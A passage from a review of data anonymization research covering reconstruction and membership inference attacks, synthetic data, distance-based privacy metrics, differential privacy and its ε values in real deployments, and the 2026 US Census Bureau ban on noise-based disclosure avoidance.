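Gadotti and colleagues wrote in July 2024 that, as far as they knew, nobody had disputed these findings. But that same month, *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) accused the Bureau of lacking rigour in its reconstruction and of using fallacious logic to confirm identities. *Harvard Data Science Review* has since accepted Abowd and colleagues' paper. The critics were right to ask for a baseline, and the 17% figure is weak evidence without one. The 95% result is much harder to dismiss. The Bureau's rules also show that the reconstructed records were sensitive. It released individual records only for a 10% sample of people and for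 areas with at least 100,000 residents, whereas the reconstruction covered everyone on a block. For the 2020 census, the Bureau added noise under differential privacy.

Even so, Gadotti and colleagues know of only one case of this kind of reconstruction on real published statistics, which the Bureau carried out as a test on the 2010 census. They consider the search for other vulnerable statistics one of the field's most important lines of research.

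### Trained models

Machine learning models tend to make more confident predictions on records from their training data than on new ones. Shokri and colleagues used this in the first membership inference attack on such models and tested it on Google's and Amazon's platforms. They trained shadow models, which imitate the target model, on similar data with and without a given record, then trained a classifier to recognise the difference. Models that fit their training data too closely usually leak more, and rare records are most at risk. Generative models can also reproduce training data directly, and researchers have got language models to output names and social security numbers. Attacks on models also need to be compared with a baseline. Fredrikson and colleagues reported that a model for dosing the drug warfarin could reveal a patient's genetic marker. McSherry replied that their adversary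 already knew the patient's dose, which is itself correlated with the marker.

Diffusion models, a newer type that learns to generate data by removing noise step by step, are also vulnerable. According to *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026), researchers had tested them for membership leaks mainly on images before that contest, which dealt with tables. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) applied an attack from the contest to two diffusion models for tables. It identified more than 10% of the tested training records with no false alarms. So an attack can seriously threaten some people even if it fails for most. But the adversary needs similar data and enough computing power to train shadow models, which would rule out many real attackers.

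### Synthetic data

Partially synthetic data are real records in which the curator has replaced only the values considered sensitive. An adversary can link these records through the remaining values, so they have the same weaknesses as other altered records. In fully synthetic data, no row belongs to a real person, so an adversary has no real records to link, but the model that generated the rows can still leak information about real people.

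People with unusual records are the most exposed. Suppose a hospital's data include one 101-year-old with a rare blood disease. A model fitted to the data may generate a few very old patients with that disease, which it would almost never do without that record. Leaving out one of many 50-year-olds with diabetes would hardly change the model. Stadler and colleagues found that their membership attack worked against outliers, even with some generators that were supposed to be differentially private, but mostly failed against other people. Annamalai and colleagues later inferred attributes of ordinary people and showed that the information came from individual records, not from population patterns. Their main attack required a lot of auxiliary information, but some versions needed less.

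Synthetic data also involve a trade-off between privacy and utility. Stadler and colleagues found that this trade-off was no better than that of some traditional techniques, including k-anonymity. Annamalai and colleagues found a poor trade-off for generators without differential privacy. They also found that privacy and accuracy depended heavily on how many artificial records they drew from the same model. Gadotti and colleagues recommend synthetic data for testing systems and exploring ideas, but warn that analysts may have to check their findings on the real data.

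### Distance as a measure of privacy

Many companies and researchers judge the privacy of synthetic data by its distance from real records. They keep some real records out of the generator's training data, then measure how far each of these records, and each synthetic record, is from the nearest training record. The synthetic data passes if it is no closer to the training data than the held-out records are, usually judged by the 5th percentile of the distances. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, looked at twelve providers and found that five offered no differential privacy and relied on similarity tests.

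This test can miss obvious leaks. If a generator copied 4% of its synthetic records straight from real patients and kept the rest far from any real record, the data could still pass, because the 5th percentile would fall among the other 96%. Some providers also count exact copies, but a tiny change to each copied record would defeat that check.

Yao and colleagues generated more than 10,000 datasets with three older types of generator, and most of them passed. The team then attacked the 100 records it expected to be most vulnerable in each setting, scoring the attacks on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy. Attacks on some records scored above 0.8, and the attacks worked equally well whether or not a dataset had passed. Choosing vulnerable records makes the problem look more common than it is, so the team also attacked every training record for one generator and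 dataset, and the attacks scored 0.6 or more on a fifth of them.

In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) report a similar view from a panel of 13 experts, who agreed that nobody should use distance metrics alone to report privacy. Domingo-Ferrer, El Emam, Francis and Muralidhar, who co-wrote the paper, have all criticised prominent attack research, so this view is not limited to people who design attacks.

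The paper also warns against misreading membership tests. These usually measure whether an adversary can tell which members of a population were in the data, for example which HIV patients took part in an HIV study. This adversary already knows that the targets have HIV. To learn a diagnosis, the adversary would have to pick out participants from the general population, and attacks of this kind were much less accurate in the paper's simulation.

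Distance tests can themselves leak information. Some products show users the test scores, and an adversary can carry out another differencing attack by comparing the scores for two datasets that differ by one guessed record. With access to the generator and the scores, Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered 78 to 100% of the outliers in the training data. Differential privacy in the generator did not stop them, because the scores came from the real data without any noise.

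Distance tests remain popular because they take little compute. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a company that releases new synthetic data every week from billions of records and cannot train many shadow models each time. It proposes estimating membership risk from the whole distribution of distances. But *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models* (2026) found that existing distance metrics were largely unreliable indicators of how well attacks on diffusion models succeed. A distance test is worth running as a quick check because it can catch a generator that mostly copies its training data, but passing it is not good evidence that the data are anonymous.

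## Differential privacy, testing by attack and the review's advice

Minimum group sizes, sticky noise and distance tests all failed against attacks their designers had not foreseen. Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2006, is meant to limit every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. It does this by limiting how much one person's data can change the output of a computation.

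### The definition

A computation M satisfies differential privacy with privacy loss ε if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs. M makes random choices, and P is the probability over those choices. The number e is about 2.718, and ε is zero or more.

Suppose D is a hospital's patient table, D′ is the same table without Maria's record, and S contains every output that would lead an insurer to raise her premium. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so including her record can make such an output at most 1.65 times as likely. With ε = 0, no patient's record can affect the probability of any output, so the output is useless.

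The definition applies to the computation, so nobody can tell from the number 312 alone whether the hospital added noise to it, whereas anyone can check whether a table is k-anonymous by looking at it. The inequality makes no assumption about what the adversary knows, so it holds even against someone who has every other patient's record, and it will still hold if more data become public later.

Randomness is essential. If M were deterministic and removing Maria's record changed its output, the original output would have probability 1 with her record and 0 without it, so no ε would satisfy the inequality.

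### Adding noise to a count

The usual way to satisfy the definition is to add random noise to a statistic. The amount depends on the statistic's sensitivity, the most that adding or removing one person can change it. For a count of diabetic patients, the sensitivity is 1. The Laplace mechanism draws noise from a distribution that falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, with a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. For ε = 0.5, the scale for this count is 1/0.5 = 2.

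Suppose the true count is 312 with Maria and 311 without her. The distances from any published value to these two numbers differ by at most 1. When the noise has a scale of 2, an extra distance of 1 makes a value less likely by a factor of e^(1/2), or about 1.65, which is the most the definition allows. About 95% of the time, the noise changes the count by no more than 6, which is less than 2% of 312.

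The same noise would swamp a count of three patients with a rare disease. Because the noise does not shrink for small groups, differential privacy suits large populations best. It also works less well for statistics that one person can change a lot. One billionaire can greatly increase a town's total income, so the curator has to cap incomes before adding them up, which can bias the total.

Privacy losses add up over several releases. If the hospital publishes ten counts with ε = 0.5 each, the total ε is at most 5. If it publishes the same count ten times with fresh noise, an adversary can average the answers and cut the standard deviation of the noise from 2.8 to 0.9, so a difference of one patient becomes easier to detect. To keep the total at 0.5, the hospital would have to give each count an ε of 0.05 and add noise with a scale of 20.

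The guarantee also covers groups, but it weakens as the group gets larger. For a family of four, an ε of 0.5 becomes 2. Someone without access to the original data cannot weaken the guarantee by processing the output further.

### How much certainty ε allows

Suppose an adversary thinks Maria's record is as likely to be in the data as not. Seeing the output can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. Dwork and Smith think society has to decide how large ε may be, but they advise against going above ln 3, about 1.10. At that value, even odds become at most 3 to 1, or 75% certainty. With ε = 12, they could rise to about 163,000 to 1, and even an adversary who started with one chance in a thousand could end up more than 99% certain.

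Gadotti and colleagues list the values that real releases have used. The last column below follows from the formula:

| Release | ε | Highest certainty from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's estimates of US broadband coverage | 0.2 | 55% |
| Google's models for predicting the next word on a phone keyboard | 0.994 to 13.69, depending on the language | 73% to 99.9999% |
| Israel's synthetic data on births | 9.98 | 99.995% |
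| Synthetic data on human trafficking from the International Organization for Migration | 12 | 99.9994% |
| Highest value in the review | 28.8 | practically 100% |

Most deployments in the review have an ε of at least 2. The percentages assume the original definition, but many systems use approximate differential privacy, a variant that allows a small extra margin, δ, in exchange for more accurate results.

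Some deployments also protect single events instead of people. Suppose a company publishes statistics on the places people visit and sets ε = 0.1 for each visit. An adversary can learn little about whether Maria went to a clinic on Tuesday. But if she made 500 visits, ε for her whole history is 50, and the pattern of her evenings could reveal where she lives. Google kept updating its COVID-19 mobility reports, so the total privacy loss for each person had no upper limit.

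Privacy is harder to protect when training a machine learning model than when publishing a count, because the algorithm goes through the data many times and each pass adds to the privacy loss. The most popular method, DP-SGD, adds noise to the model's updates during training. In 2024 Gadotti and colleagues wrote that matching the accuracy of ordinary models with a small ε was still an open problem. Google's keyboard models were an encouraging exception. The company says they were the first in real use trained directly on people's data with an ε below 1, though only for some languages.

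### The US census

The US Census Bureau's use of differential privacy for the 2020 census is the most important deployment so far. The Bureau adopted it after carrying out a reconstruction attack on its own 2010 statistics. Differential privacy allowed the Bureau to publish its whole method, so outsiders could check the guarantee and analysts could allow for the noise. The older method, swapping households, had required the Bureau to keep details secret.

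Many data users objected that the noise made the statistics less accurate, and some alleged that it biased the figures for minorities. Others found that the noise had very little effect. Differential privacy was also expensive. Schneider, Bailie and Iacobucci (2025), in *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off*, point out that a large team of experts needed more than five years to apply it to a census with seven questions.

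The US government has since banned the method for new official statistics from the Census Bureau. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, forbids the Bureau from adding noise to any statistical product. The Bureau must instead make figures coarser, for example by rounding them or using wider age bands, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data. The 2020 results will not change.

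The Bureau presents the order as a response to concerns that noise made its statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. A rounded figure is easier to interpret than a noisy one, but rounding and withholding involve no randomness, so statistics protected only in these ways cannot be differentially private. Federal law still requires confidentiality, and exact answers to many questions reveal individual records, so the Bureau will probably have to answer fewer questions. It acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the detail it publishes, especially for small areas and groups.

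APDU, an association of data users, predicts in *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026) that the order will lead to less privacy, less usable data, or both. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, write that the order moves the Census Bureau closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau itself has called insufficient.

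Accounts of what the Census Bureau will stop publishing differ. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that Bureau leaders told a statistics conference in August that they were not discontinuing any data products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports, based on attendees' notes from the same meeting, that officials confirmed whole datasets would disappear. Both could be true if a product survives with fewer tables.

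Because of the order, the Bureau indefinitely postponed the 2025 one-year estimates from the American Community Survey, its large annual survey of households, on 4 August, according to IHEP (2026), one of more than 100 organizations that signed a letter of protest. The Bureau had earlier dropped a plan to use differential privacy for this survey, so the order affects more than that one technique. The Bureau expects to finish moving the survey to permitted methods by 2029 and plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

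### Attacking a system that has a proof

Nobody needs to test a correctly built system against attacks if ε is small, because the proof covers them all. When ε is 12, the proof rules out very little. Gadotti and colleagues argue that such a system may still protect people well, and that researchers should attack it to find out.

The real risk is probably lower than ε suggests. The guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows the entire dataset except for one bit, which almost no real adversary does. ε is also only an upper limit, and mathematicians sometimes later prove a smaller one for the same computation. In experiments, models trained with a large ε have resisted some attacks that work on models trained without differential privacy. Abowd and colleagues found that their reconstruction attack on the 2010 census would not work on the 2020 data, but because ε was large, they could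 not rule out other attacks.

But in 2024 Gadotti and colleagues knew of only two studies that had tested deployed systems against practical attacks. One was the census study, in which the attack failed. The other, by members of their own team, found that Apple's system could reveal sensitive facts about a user, such as political orientation. Apple's system adds noise on each person's device, whereas the review mainly covers systems with a trusted curator. These two results do not establish that a large ε is usually safe.

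An audit can use an attack to find a lower bound on ε. The tester runs the system many times, with a target record in half of the runs, and uses the attack to guess which runs included it. Suppose the guess is "included" for 60% of the runs with the record and 2% of those without it. For the set of outputs that lead to this guess, the definition of differential privacy requires 0.60 ≤ e^ε × 0.02. So ε must be at least ln 30, or about 3.4, ignoring sampling error.

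If the company had promised ε = 1, the audit has exposed a fault. Researchers have repeatedly found such faults in programs that added too little noise or leaked information through the way computers round numbers. If the company had promised ε = 12, the audit shows only that the smallest ε for which the guarantee holds is between 3.4 and 12. A better attack might raise the lower limit, but failed attacks can't reduce the upper one, however many are tried. QuerySnout, the automated search described earlier, beat the best manual attacks on two query systems, so a tester who had relied on the manual attacks would have underestimated the leak.

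Formalists can object that this brings back the cycle of attack and repair that differential privacy was supposed to end. A company can fix a query system after someone breaks it, but it can't recall a published dataset. Audit results also can't be summed across releases the way privacy losses can. Two releases may each survive the same attack and still expose someone when an adversary combines them.

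Gadotti and colleagues argue that differential privacy, even with a large ε, is probably still the best way to assess risks systematically and prevent the most serious attacks. They are answering a pragmatic objection that they raise themselves. If curators can rarely use a small ε, they could skip differential privacy, test an ordinary release against attacks, and rely on contracts and access controls for the rest.

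That answer is reasonable. To calculate any finite ε for a person, the curator has to limit how much each person can affect the result and keep track of every release. This helps protect people with unusual records, who are the most exposed to attacks on other kinds of aggregates. But the protection comes from the limits and the noise, and an ε of 12 should not reassure anyone by itself. The formalists' objection is strongest for permanent public releases, because the curator can't respond to a new attack. A good audit is more useful for a query system with logs and known users, because the curator can still change the system.

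### What the review advises

Gadotti and colleagues advise data holders to combine formal methods with tests against attacks, and they consider such tests necessary when ε is large. They also recommend safety margins, since attacks will improve. In some cases, they write, a data holder may be able to tolerate membership inference, for example if an attack would take a lot of effort and legal risk for little gain. But a successful membership attack can also be a sign that worse ones are possible.

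Gadotti and colleagues ask researchers to study more realistic adversaries. Attacks that require detailed data about many other people can reveal a weakness, but they provide little evidence of whether anyone is "reasonably likely" to exploit it. The intruder test on Google's search data, by contrast, measured what people could do with public sources and limited time.

The review describes a growing gap between the risks that research has identified and the policies and enforcement meant to address them. It also predicts that regulators will want to see attack tests, particularly when ε is large. It does not list recommendations for regulators. One can infer that they should check claims of anonymity more often and ask for the results of such tests, but the review does not say so directly.

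The EDPB's draft guidelines take a similar approach. They tell data holders to assess how well identification techniques work, especially whether the results are precise and reliable enough to distinguish a person. They also expect data holders to consider capable adversaries. In one example, a court case about a press release, the relevant readers included investigative journalists, who are better at research than the average person.

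The board is less demanding about old data and does not require organizations to reassess datasets they judged anonymous under the 2014 opinion, although it calls periodic checks good practice. This fits poorly with the review's warning that attacks improve, because a dataset that passed in 2015 may have been assessed against much weaker attacks than an adversary could use today.

### Why adoption is slow

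Differential privacy is twenty years old, and researchers have written thousands of papers about it, but few organizations use it. *A quantitative analysis of the use of anonymization in biomedical research* notes that medical researchers have not widely adopted differential privacy or synthetic data, because both are complex and need a lot of infrastructure.

Schneider and colleagues think the main obstacle is that every use of differential privacy requires its own design. A retailer that wants to share sales data must decide which dataset to protect, whether the protection applies to customers, transactions or shops, which variables it covers, and what standard it must meet. A value of ε is meaningful only after these decisions are made. Researchers have defined more than 200 variants of differential privacy, and some companies advertise the term without disclosing which settings they use.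 Schneider and colleagues warn that the result is often "privacy theater".

Schneider and colleagues also doubt that better software will solve the problem. Gadotti and colleagues were encouraged by free libraries such as Harvard's OpenDP, which make differential privacy easier to apply. Schneider and colleagues reply that OpenDP had no stable release after five years, and that most of the work involves decisions that no library can automate. In their view, anonymization works in business only for questions much broader than the unit of protection, such as how common a disease is in a large city. For other purposes, they recommend combining simpler measures, including secure access systems, deletion policies and agreements with users.

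Lestyán, Letrone and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymity-washing*, put more of the blame on regulators and training. They found that legal guidance lacked technical detail, while research papers were too difficult for many engineers who have to anonymize data. As a result, organizations kept using weak methods such as k-anonymity and presented the data as anonymous, sometimes without meaning to deceive. They call for better training, clearer technical guidance and closer cooperation between regulators, researchers and industry.

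The EDPB's draft addresses part of this criticism, since the European guidance had not changed since 2014, but organizations would still have to design a system for each use. Gadotti and colleagues hope that testing against realistic attacks will speed up adoption, because it would let organizations justify a larger ε and so publish more accurate data. But experts would also have to test each new system, and a shortage of experts is one reason adoption has been slow. The advice is therefore more practical for large organizations, such as statistical offices and technology companies, than for a small hospital with one dataset to share.
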